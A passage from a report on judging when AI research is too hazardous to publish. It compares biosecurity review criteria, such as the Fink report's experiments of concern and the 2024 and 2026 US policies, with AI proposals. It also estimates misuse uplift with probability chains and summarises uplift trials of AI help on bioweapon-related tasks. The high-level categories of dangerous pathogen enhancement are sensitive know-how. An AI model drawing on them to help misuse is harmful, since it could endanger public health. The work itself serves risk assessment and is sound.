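Navaie describes the code as "not a validated intervention". In a test on three papers, a second reader agreed with the first on 83 percent of the scores for research practices. The test did not cover the five-part template, so it offers no evidence that committees would fill it in consistently.

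### How written criteria can backfire

The Partnership on AI, Wasil and colleagues, and Navaie name no organization that has adopted their criteria. The Partnership on AI frankly describes what could go wrong with its proposal, and much of this applies to the other proposals.

Written criteria can give reviewers a false sense of security. Reviewers who think they have covered every risk may be less careful than those who know they have not, especially if they look at the work only once. Wasil and colleagues likewise worry that researchers could complete their questionnaire as a formality or use it to rationalize a decision they had already made.

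Criteria also create incentives. Authors may hide the risks most likely to get a paper rejected, and companies may draw attention to minor problems and away from their main business. If papers that contribute more get more scrutiny, authors also have a reason to play down their achievements. This last worry seems minor, because authors who call their own work trivial are unlikely to get it into a good conference.

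Reviewers with different values, cultures and tolerance for risk will disagree about which papers are too dangerous to publish in full. The Partnership on AI suggests international human rights law as common ground, and observes that peer review works even though reviewers often disagree. Human rights law should help more with a paper on surveillance than with one on cyberattacks, where reviewers can agree that the harm would be terrible and still give estimates of its likelihood that differ a hundredfold.

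In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to include a statement of "broader impact". The organizers wanted them to discuss both good and bad effects, but some authors wrote only about benefits, roughly as the US National Science Foundation uses the phrase, and others thought they should discuss only harms. The conference's 2021 checklist used the plainer phrase "negative societal impacts".

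Redacting a paper's discussion of misuse, so that it does not help misusers, also prevents outside readers from noticing a danger in it that the reviewers missed. Navaie's public log of restrictions is a reasonable compromise. It records the kinds of material withheld, the disclosure level, the date of the next review and the names of the people who signed, so that outsiders can challenge a restriction without learning how the misuse would work.

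## Written criteria in biosecurity

Biologists have had written criteria for dangerous research since 2004, and AI reviewers can copy them. Biosecurity means preventing the deliberate misuse of biology, while biosafety means preventing accidents. A full biosecurity test has three steps. First, a list of worrying results determines which projects need a closer look. Reviewers then weigh the risks of those projects against their benefits. Finally, someone plans how to communicate the findings. The US government has rewritten its version several times, most recently in July 2026, when it cut the communication step to a paragraph.

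### A list that triggers review

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The Fink report, as biologists usually call it, listed seven "experiments of concern". The committee wanted informed scientists to discuss them before anyone did the work or, failing that, before anyone published it in full detail. They were experiments that would:

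- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen (a disease-causing microbe) resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, meaning more harmful to those it infects, or make a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change the range of species it infects
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The NSABB adapted this list in 2007. It combined drug resistance and escape from detection into one category, and replaced "weaponization", which biologists understood in different ways, with the ability to disseminate an agent. It also added one category for making a whole population more susceptible to disease and another for creating a new pathogen or bringing back an extinct one. The board's categories describe the information, products or technologies that research produces, which makes them easier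 to apply to a finished paper than a list of experiments.

Research can fit a category on the list without being of concern. For each category, the board gave examples that would probably be of concern and examples that probably would not. Instructions for making a seasonal flu strain as deadly as the 1918 pandemic strain would probably be of concern, but weakening a virus to make a vaccine probably would not, even when it changes which species the virus infects.

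The work also has to meet the general definition of dual use research of concern, which at first covered only results that could be directly misapplied. By 2024 the government had reworded the definition to cover results that could be misused "with no, or only minor, modification". This is a rough test of marginal uplift, because it depends on how much work the paper leaves for someone who wants to misuse it. The board admitted that any such judgment is subjective.

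The Partnership on AI's six features of riskier research serve a similar purpose for AI but are much less precise. Precise criteria are easier to write in biology, because most ways of making a pathogen more dangerous fit into a few categories. An AI paper might help with fraud, surveillance, hacking or propaganda, and a list that covered all of these in the same detail would be very long.

### Weighing risk against benefit

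Keim, in *Communication of Dual Use Research*, a set of slides on the board's plans, contrasted two ways of spotting a security concern: "I'll know it when I see it" and a systematic evaluation. The board chose the systematic approach and wrote questions for researchers and reviewers. Combined and shortened, the ones about risk are:

- What information does the work provide, and how novel is it?
- Could someone misuse it directly, or only together with other information? Is that other information already available?
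- What kind of harm could follow, and how many people, animals or plants might it affect?
- Do countermeasures exist?
- How much skill and equipment would a misuser need?
- Could misuse happen now, soon or only years from now?
- Does the work reveal a weakness in public health preparedness?
- Would publishing it as it stands lead to public misunderstanding or panic?

To assess benefit, reviewers consider how the information could help public health, agriculture or the environment, whether other scientists could use it, and how soon the benefits would arrive. They then judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks, without using scores or a formula.

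These questions cover most of the terms in the formula for expected extra harm. Skill and equipment affect N and Δp, and the number of victims affects H. The questions mainly omit T, the lead time, because the one about timing concerns when a misuser might act, not when another laboratory might publish. The omission is surprising because two laboratories independently engineered the H5N1 bird flu viruses that caused a public controversy in 2011.

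*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) is a more recent framework that turns the answers into a decision. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues wrote it for the Meselson Center, which studies biological threats at the research organization RAND. The center's researchers answer up to 26 questions on two forms, the first while drafting a proposal and the second once the project is under way. They complete both forms again before publishing.

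Some of the answers are scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and consequences. Together they place the work in one of four groups:

| Risk group | What the center does |
|---|---|
| Low | Takes no special action |
| Intermediate | Publishes the results without hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Shares the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Does not do the research |

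A project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2, for example, falls in the intermediate group. The scores do not measure benefit, so the center's leaders have to weigh that separately and may depart from the table. Researchers can still see in advance which kind of release a given score points to, which they could not do with the NSABB's questions or the AI proposals.

Funders can ask something that a reviewer of a finished paper cannot, namely whether a safer project would do as well. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, builds this into NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*. A quick screen picks out proposals that involve known pandemic pathogens, changes that could make an agent cause large-scale harm, or agents whose risk nobody knows. Funders should support work that could cause widespread harm only if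 the researchers can:

- show that they will do it safely, securely and responsibly
- show that they have minimized the remaining risk
- give adequate assurance of substantial public health benefits in the near term, with a plausible plan to distribute them fairly around the world
- show that no safer research could reach the same public health goals

This test is much harder to pass than one that only requires benefits to exceed risks. A study could have large expected benefits and still fail because they would take 20 years to arrive, or because the same money would do nearly as much good if spent on a vaccine. Few basic AI papers would pass a comparable test, so it would make sense only for the small number that could lead to a catastrophe.

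Where national rules are lacking, NTI refers funders to guidance from the World Health Organization. The WHO's 2022 framework for the responsible use of the life sciences gives governments, institutions and scientists principles and practical tools for managing biological risks, including those of dual-use research. It is advice for them to adapt and is not legally binding.

### Planning the communication

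The last step in the NSABB's procedure, after reviewers have chosen a form of release, is a communication plan. Much of the board's advice on this step is about public trust. It suggests editorials, press releases, prepared answers and talking points that explain why scientists did the work and how they kept it safe. One suggested talking point is that the national security implications received thorough consideration. Such communication may prevent a panic, but it doesn't make misuse harder.

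The board's advice to start reviewing before submission is more useful. Scientists describe their findings in grant applications, seminars, posters and web pages long before they submit a manuscript, so a review at submission may come too late to contain a hazard. AI researchers who post code while they work have the same problem.

Before applicants receive funding, NTI wants them to identify which data might be sensitive, set out who has to approve the release of those data and describe how to limit misuse. Applicants also need a plan to pause and tell the funder if they find something dangerous that they did not expect.

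### US policy since 2024

In May 2024 the US government merged its earlier rules into one policy with two categories. A project fell into Category 1, dual use research of concern, if it involved a listed pathogen or toxin, if reviewers could reasonably expect it to produce one of nine outcomes, and if it met the general definition of such research. Category 2 covered work that could produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, or that used an extinct or eradicated pandemic pathogen.

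The U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy* (2024) gave reviewers benchmarks for Category 2. A pathogen had pandemic potential if it could probably spread widely and uncontrollably among humans and cause moderate to severe disease. Uncontrollable spread usually meant that each infected person would infect more than one other person on average. To judge severity, reviewers could compare the shares of patients who were hospitalized or died.

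The virus that causes COVID-19 met the definition in early 2020, when about 14 percent of US patients with confirmed infections were hospitalized and 5.4 percent died. It no longer met the definition in May 2024, because people had vaccines, treatments and immunity. Ebola has often killed more than 30 percent of patients, but the natural virus did not meet the definition because it spreads mainly through direct contact with body fluids and no outbreak had become a pandemic.

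The guidance treats severity and spread as separate questions, and it judges a hazard against the defenses that exist at the time. Reviewers of AI papers could do the same. For example, a paper on a software flaw should get a lower hazard rating once most users have installed the patch.

The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order that called for its replacement. The order allowed 120 days to replace it, according to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), but the government took more than 14 months. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026, and the White House released it on July 28.

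The new policy centers on "dangerous gain-of-function research", which enhances a biological agent in ways that make it more dangerous. The policy lists seven outcomes that closely resemble those on the NSABB's 2007 list. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to an approach based on the possible consequences of research. That description is accurate for pathogens, but the policy still uses a list of outcomes.

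The consequences of a match have changed more. The federal government will not fund a project that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". If a project only has the potential to meet those conditions, the researchers and their institution must prepare a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to keep the project from meeting them. A single independent body then reviews the project before an agency can fund it.

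The policy counts an outcome as a potential one if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It gives no percentage, so one expert might draw the line at 1 percent and another at 10. The negative consequences it covers can include an information hazard, so reviewers should consider what someone could learn from the results and misuse, as well as what might escape from the laboratory.

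Scientists gave the policy mixed reviews. Even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that the policy's vague wording would complicate the rules, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

The policy offers very little guidance on publication. Authors describe their precautions in a cover letter if the journal asks, and journals should consider setting up review procedures for potentially dangerous work. The policy has no questions for judging a manuscript, so an editor would get more help from the NSABB's 2007 tools.

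As of early December 2026, the U.S. government's policy is official but still being implemented. The National Institutes of Health notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, while another gives them 180. The 120-day deadline passed on November 17, and the 180-day deadline is January 16, 2027.

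### Research done on computers

Most AI papers about biology describe purely computational work, which the main biosecurity tests do not cover. The 2026 policy does not prohibit such work, even when it designs new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent in a laboratory. NTI's guidance for funders also leaves out computational work for now. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

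The reason for the exemption, as participants at a National Academies workshop observed in April 2025, is that computational work typically poses no risk on its own, since making a harmful agent still takes specialized knowledge, resources and a laboratory. But they also warned that a model or dataset can become dangerous in combination with other tools, and that a tool's intended use is a poor guide to its hazard. One comparison was with a 3D printer, which can make guns though most people buy one for other purposes.

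The workshop brought together 250 people, who suggested judging computational research by:

- its benefits to society
- a model's predictive power and scope
- its technical capability, including what it could design
- how easy it is to get and use
- oversight, provenance and control of access
- the potential for misuse and malicious intent
- disproportionate effects on particular groups

The participants set no levels for these, so they are closer to headings than criteria. Some also recommended "if-then" commitments, in which reviewers agree beforehand on what they will do if a particular capability appears. Such commitments would help with AI, where a model that seems harmless at review may become useful to someone who wants to misuse it once another group publishes a missing piece. Most participants wanted an authoritative working group to develop the ideas into a framework for information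 hazards.

A proposal published in *Science* in 2026 goes further and assigns levels to data. Its reasoning is that an AI model's abilities depend on what it learned from. When developers left certain virus data out of the training of two biology models, ESM3 and Evo 2, the models did worse on tasks about viruses. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, set out five biosecurity data levels for newly created data:

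| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics among animals | Checks on the user's identity |
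| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Enhanced traits, in variants from families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work with the data inside a secure computing environment and take out only results that had passed a check.

The levels link a hazard to a form of release more directly than US policy does. Bloomfield and colleagues assume, however, that models need laboratory measurements of what a virus does, and some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive. If sequences turn out to be enough, the levels will need revision.

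Bloomfield and colleagues criticize US policy as too vague because it makes scientists judge what is "reasonably anticipated", but their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 all begin with "reasonably anticipated" too. They want an independent board to turn the levels into objective rules that specify virus families, types of data and quantities. Until that happens, two laboratories could easily place the same dataset at different levels.

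Another worry is delay in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that otherwise praises the proposal, considers how it would have worked early in that outbreak. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This exception would have to work within days, since scientists most need the data early on, when they know the least about the disease.

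Access to the models needs separate rules. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes risk levels for the tools, criteria for legitimate users, and ways to verify that users meet them. Together with the data levels, these would cover the data and models that an AI paper might release, but not the written method.

### The criteria compared

Biosecurity bodies are much better than AI reviewers at describing severity, mainly because epidemiologists already had ways to measure it. AI companies and the nonprofits that advise them pay more attention to how soon others will find a result and to acceleration, which the biosecurity tests don't cover. None of the main lists of questions includes reversibility, even though publication is very hard to undo.

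In the table, "named" means the criteria mention a factor, "defined" means they explain what counts, and "levels" means they give a scale or threshold. The later AI proposals are by Wasil and colleagues (2023) and Navaie (2026).

| Factor | AI companies | Partnership on AI | Later AI proposals | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal uplift | Named by OpenAI; not defined; no levels | Named; defined loosely as what the paper itself adds; no levels | Named in part, in Navaie's threat model; not defined; no levels | Named; defined by how much modification misuse needs; Atanda and colleagues give levels for likelihood |
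| Independent discovery and lead time | Named by OpenAI; not defined; no levels | Named in its draft questions; not defined; no levels | Wasil and colleagues use a separate scheme for timing; not in Navaie's template | Not named by the NSABB, which asks about novelty |
| Severity and breadth | Not in OpenAI's list | Named as scale; not defined; no levels | Named; Wasil and colleagues set a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $1 billion | Named; defined; levels |
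| Reversibility | Not in OpenAI's list | Not among its six features | Not named | Not among the NSABB's questions |
| Countermeasures | Named in Google DeepMind's reported policy on security flaws; no levels | Named in its draft questions; no levels | Named by Navaie as a condition for wider release; no levels | Named; Atanda and colleagues give levels |
| Benefit to defenders | Named only as part of wider benefits; no levels | Implied by a question about regretting not publishing | Named by Wasil and colleagues only as part of wider benefits; no levels | Named as public health benefit; NTI sets a minimum |
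| Acceleration | Named by Anthropic; not defined; no levels | Implied by "paradigm shift" | Named by Wasil and colleagues; not defined; no levels | Not named |
| Rule linking the answers to a form of release | None published for hazards in general | None | A plausible catastrophe prompts Wasil and colleagues to consider alternatives; Navaie has release levels but no rule | Atanda and colleagues link each risk group to a form of release |

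## Estimating how much a paper would help a misuser

Most of the written criteria mention marginal uplift in some form, but a reviewer who wants a figure has to work it out. For any one kind of actor, marginal uplift is the difference between two probabilities:

Δp = chance of success with the paper − chance of success without it

The probabilities with and without the paper refer to the same actor, harm and period. Both account for everything else the actor could use, including AI models. If a group has a 0.4 percent chance of a successful attack this year without the paper and a 0.5 percent chance with it, the uplift is 0.1 percentage points, as in the hypothetical example of 20 groups.

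Studies of AI assistance often report a ratio instead. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing people's performance with an AI model by their performance without it, which makes it easier to compare tasks measured in different units. But a ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 20 to 40 percent or from one in a million to two in a million. When people have no chance of success without the model, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. That is sensible, but the formula for expected extra harm uses the difference between the two probabilities, which may still be tiny.

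### Making the estimate

For the imaginary voice paper, a reviewer might proceed like this:

1. Choose the actor. "Criminals" is too broad, because a lone scammer and an organized gang would get different things from the paper. Suppose the reviewer picks a small gang with one competent programmer.
2. Fix the baseline on a stated date. It would include the voice-copying services that anyone can already pay for, and a chatbot that helps with the code.
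3. List the steps to harm. The gang has to decide that copied voices are worth trying, get a working system, find a recording of someone the victim trusts, hold a convincing conversation and collect the money.
4. Find the steps that the paper eases. It helps the gang get a working system, and it may make a recording easier to find, since a shorter one will do.
5. Estimate the change. If the gang would have got a working system nine times out of ten anyway, the paper can raise that chance by 0.1 at most.
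6. Ask whether another step still blocks the actor. If banks stop nearly all such payments, a perfect voice gains the gang very little.

Authors usually know better than anyone which step of a misuser's plan their work makes easier. But if the misuse is fraud, they are much less likely to know how often banks stop a payment, so a reviewer may learn more from a fraud investigator than from another machine learning expert.

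Shevlane and Dafoe object to part of this procedure. They argue that researchers shouldn't excuse a paper because it adds only a little to the existing literature, and should ask what decision they want the whole field to make. They have a point, since many small additions can add up to a large one. But a reviewer who ignores the existing literature can't tell a dangerous paper from a routine one, so it seems better to estimate each paper's uplift and consider the combined effect of many papers separately.

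### Multiplying the steps

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, put the steps into a simple model of biological attacks. The actor has to complete every step and the steps are independent, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. With five steps at 0.3 each, that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.0024. Some invented cases show how much depends on the other steps:

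| Chances at the five steps, and what the paper changes | Without the paper | With the paper | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 at each; the paper raises one to 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.0049 | 0.0024 |
| The same, but another step is at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 at each; the paper raises one to 1 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.066 |
| 0.9 at four and 0.001 at the fifth; the paper raises the fifth to 0.3 | 0.0007 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

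In the top row, the paper doubles the actor's chance of success. If all 20 groups in the earlier example were like this actor and made one attempt a year, the expected harm would be about 490 casualties instead of 200. The actor with a 0.9 chance at each step gains 27 times as much in absolute terms, even though its chance of success rises by only a ninth.

Sandberg and Nelson assume that there are many weak actors and few strong ones, and that an actor's chance of completing a step follows an S-shaped curve. The chance stays low for weak actors, then climbs steeply and levels off for strong ones. On these assumptions, a biological attack would probably come from one of the few strong actors.

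A strong actor's advantage over a weak one shrinks quickly as the number of steps in an attack falls. An actor with a 0.9 chance of success at each step is 243 times as likely to complete five steps as an actor with a 0.3 chance, but only nine times as likely to complete two. If there are 100 weak actors for every strong one, a successful five-step attack is more likely to come from a strong actor, and a successful two-step attack from a weak one. A paper that lets people skip steps, perhaps by including an easy-to-use tool, can therefore change which actors the reviewer should worry about.

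When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors in the model the most, which is why the paper in the bottom row does so much damage. Knowing which step is hardest therefore helps a reviewer a good deal in identifying which papers to worry about.

Zero is a strong claim, though, so before writing it down a reviewer should at least consider how a determined actor would get around the obstacle. A group that lacks a skill may hire someone who has it, switch to another kind of attack or keep trying. Three independent tries at a step with a 0.3 chance of success give about a 0.66 chance of completing it. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a review of a US government model built from branching sequences of probabilities, warns that such models are not enough on their own for assessing terrorism risk.

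Multiplication also magnifies errors. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) applied a five-step chain to data from an OpenAI trial. In the trial, 50 people planned a biological attack with a chatbot and the internet, and 50 planned one with the internet alone. Experts scored the accuracy of each part of the plans from 0 to 10. Walsh used these scores as stand-ins for the chance of completing each step and assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll was 500 deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

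Those totals correspond to a typical chance of about 0.35 at each step without the chatbot and 0.44 with it. Multiplying the chances together turned modest differences, which could have been noise, into a more than threefold increase. Walsh presents the exercise as notional and acknowledges that planning an attack is different from carrying it out. A score of 4 out of 10 for a written plan doesn't mean a 40 percent chance of success in a laboratory.

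### Actors who can use a result but not discover it

Publication gives the most help to actors in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who can apply a result but could not discover it themselves. In the invented example, an average uplift of 0.001 could come from very uneven gains. Perhaps 15 of the 20 groups gain nothing because they fail at a later step, one gains nothing because it already has the result, and the other four gain 0.005 each. The total is still 0.02 extra attacks a year, but a restriction that stopped those four would remove all of it.

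Which misusers a paper would help depends on what the researchers release. An insight that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had will help even very capable actors. Code matters more to less capable actors, because the strongest can rebuild it from the paper. Trained weights matter most to actors who can't afford to train a model, and ready-made software helps even the least capable.

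Shevlane and Dafoe argue that reviewers should consider everyone who might misuse a result, not just the most capable. They are responding to a defense that authors sometimes give for a release, that a hostile government could do the work anyway. Many governments could rebuild a model from a paper, but that doesn't mean they would have had the idea in the first place.

### Trials of AI assistance

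Trials that give some people an AI model and others only the internet come closest to measuring uplift. Early trials by OpenAI and RAND compared the groups' written plans for biological attacks, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Four teams have since gone further.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a trial done entirely on computers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon in which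 people wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks in eight weeks | 5.2 percent completed all three, against 6.6 percent | Ratio of 0.79, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 employees with no laboratory experience | A three-day experiment with bacteria | 3 of 5 succeeded at the first attempt, against 1 of 5 | Too few people to establish an effect |
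| Zhang | Novices | Eight sets of biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little training | Written attack plans | "Material uplift" in one field of four, radiological | Experts judged plans that nobody carried out |

Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance, randomly assigned participants to two groups, and did not tell the staff who judged the results which group each participant was in. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked without guidance on tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Both groups could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but only one could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with their safety filters off.

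The trial is weaker evidence against uplift than the headline figures suggest. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

After the trial, the team devised an analysis that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the team tracked. The best reading is probably a modest benefit, but the data are compatible with no benefit or with more than a doubling of the chance of success.

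A trial like this could not detect the uplift in the invented example, because researchers would normally need nearly a million people in each group to detect a rise from 6.6 to 6.7 percent. Researchers can measure large changes at single steps, but reviewers then have to judge what those changes mean for the whole chain.

In the Los Alamos pilot, specialists helped volunteers who got stuck. The groups were so small that a gap of 3 to 1 or more in favor of AI would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues think uplift studies should focus on recording where and why people fail, rather than on reaching statistical significance. Those records would help reviewers, who need to know which steps block people. For example, while preparing the pilot, the team found that a version of ChatGPT with video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines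 that had none.

The effect was much larger for tasks done on computers. Zhang's participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems, and AI models working alone often did better than novices who used them. The novices evidently weren't getting the most out of the models, so more practice might raise the uplift.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude from this literature that AI currently helps more with digital tasks than with physical ones. They warn against comparing the figures directly, because a written test and a laboratory task measure different things. They also report a dispute about tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words. According to a later analysis, people overstate this barrier, so laboratory trials understate the risk.

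### How well experts predict uplift

Reviewers normally have to guess at uplift without a trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues tested how well experts do this in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues.

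| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast of the superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of the virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. However, they estimated uplift, the gap between the two rates, no worse than the rest. Their median estimates of the two rates were 10 percentage points apart, compared with 15 for the whole sample and 8 for the superforecasters. These comparisons are rough because there were only 17 virologists, but they suggest that a specialist can misjudge how easy a task is and still have a reasonable idea of how much a new tool would help.

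Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the result of a future trial would change their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak caused by people, whether by accident or on purpose. If the trial found that AI raised novices' success rate in the laboratory fivefold, from 5 to 25 percent, the median forecast of that risk in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. In a simple chain of probabilities for one actor, the risk would also have risen fivefold. The forecasters presumably thought much of the risk came from accidents and from skilled people, and that helping novices would barely affect either.

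### Applying the trials to a paper

None of these trials tested a research paper, and perhaps no trial has. Such a trial would be fairly simple to design. Both groups would have the existing literature and the same AI models, and one would also have the unpublished paper.

The practical problems are worse. According to an organizer's post published by METR (2026), the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Few papers could justify that much money and work, and every participant given the paper would learn the hazardous result.

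A smaller test would be feasible for many AI papers. A few trusted programmers could try to build a harmless version of the system from the abstract, while others worked from the full draft. If both groups succeeded within a week, withholding the method would achieve little. If only the group with the full draft succeeded, the reviewer would have evidence that the draft helps with one important step, but would have learned nothing about the other steps a misuser would need to complete.

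Without such a test, reviewers can still learn from the trials that people who have instructions may be unable to follow them. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* cites interviews indicating that even virologists familiar with the system would find the published laboratory synthesis of poliovirus very difficult and slow to repeat. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that novices needed to see the work done. A written methods section would help them less than either.

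This is less reassuring for most AI papers, because misusing them may not require a laboratory. Someone running code or generating text can test each attempt immediately and repeat it easily. For a paper on automated fraud, the large effect in Zhang's trial therefore seems more relevant than the small effects in the laboratory.

The effect sizes themselves don't carry over to papers. A chatbot can answer questions and find mistakes, which a paper can't. But the trials mostly tested help with established procedures, whereas a new paper may contain something nobody has published before. So the figure of 1.4 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a paper could add.

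### How much uplift is too much

AI companies use uplift to decide whether their own models are too dangerous to release, but the commitments that Vaccaro and colleagues quote from the companies' safety frameworks don't include a numerical threshold. OpenAI promises to track whether models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, and Anthropic promises to identify whether they "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. The companies also test for uplift in ways that outsiders can't compare.

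*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable", with no measurable condition. With wording this vague, two reviewers who agree on how much a paper would help a misuser could still disagree about whether that help is "meaningful".

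Gupta and colleagues define uplift as material if the improvement is statistically significant and equals at least 10 percent of the scale on which experts score the plans. The same measure must meet both conditions when people use AI to write a plan from scratch and when they use it to improve an existing plan. The team set this rule before testing. When the model failed in the radiological field, Amazon changed the model and tested it again before broader release.

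This is much better than an adjective, but the threshold is high. One of the team's measures is the estimated chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that a plan leads to mass casualties, and a rise of 9 percentage points would not count as material. In the invented example, with everything else unchanged, a yearly uplift of 9 points for each of the 20 groups would mean 18,000 expected casualties. No single threshold for Δp works for every paper, because an uplift that is acceptable for petty fraud would be intolerable for a pandemic.

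Researchers also disagree about which mistake to avoid. Gupta and colleagues make many comparisons, so they apply a strict statistical correction to avoid mistaking noise for uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, so researchers should also report uncorrected results and recruit enough people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect large enough to worry about. They also want a team that claims safety to show that any effect is smaller than a limit it set beforehand. Their approach is better for a paper that could contribute to a catastrophe, because "no significant difference" may only mean that the trial was too small.

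### Old baselines

A baseline goes out of date quickly. METR notes that developers launched four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running in the summer of 2025. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reported that leading models matched or exceeded human experts on tasks that combined biology and software. In one laboratory test, a model wrote and ran a protocol for a robot that assembled DNA.

Better public models can raise or lower a paper's uplift. If a model can already supply what the paper contains, the paper adds little, and a reviewer can check this by asking a current model for the same help. But if the model makes the other steps a misuser must take easier, the paper becomes more dangerous.

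If AI has raised four of the steps in the same five-step chain from 0.3 to 0.6, a paper that raises the remaining step from 0.3 to 0.6 still doubles the total, but now from about 0.039 to 0.078. The uplift is 16 times what it was before AI improved the other steps. A reviewer who relied on an old estimate would miss this change, which is a realistic worry because AI agents are getting better at implementing papers.

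Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure a release's risk by comparing it with what competitors have already released, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. A reviewer should record what was public on the day of the estimate and how much of it had appeared in the past year or two.

The organizer's post recommends large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of new models in between. It accepts that a company might run a somewhat higher risk for a few months and tighten a model's safeguards if the next trial finds a problem, but only for releases that the company can reverse. Publication usually can't be reversed, so a reviewer can't count on the next trial to correct a mistake.

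### Novices and experts

The laboratory trials recruited novices, and Gupta and colleagues excluded people with medium or high skill. That makes sense for testing whether AI could turn an amateur into a threat, but the results provide little evidence about the trained people in the middle of Shevlane and Dafoe's zone, who could apply a new result but would not have thought of it.

Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training in biology to gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with problems. Even specialists may learn from AI, since the best model scored 43.8 percent on a virology troubleshooting test, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1 percent.

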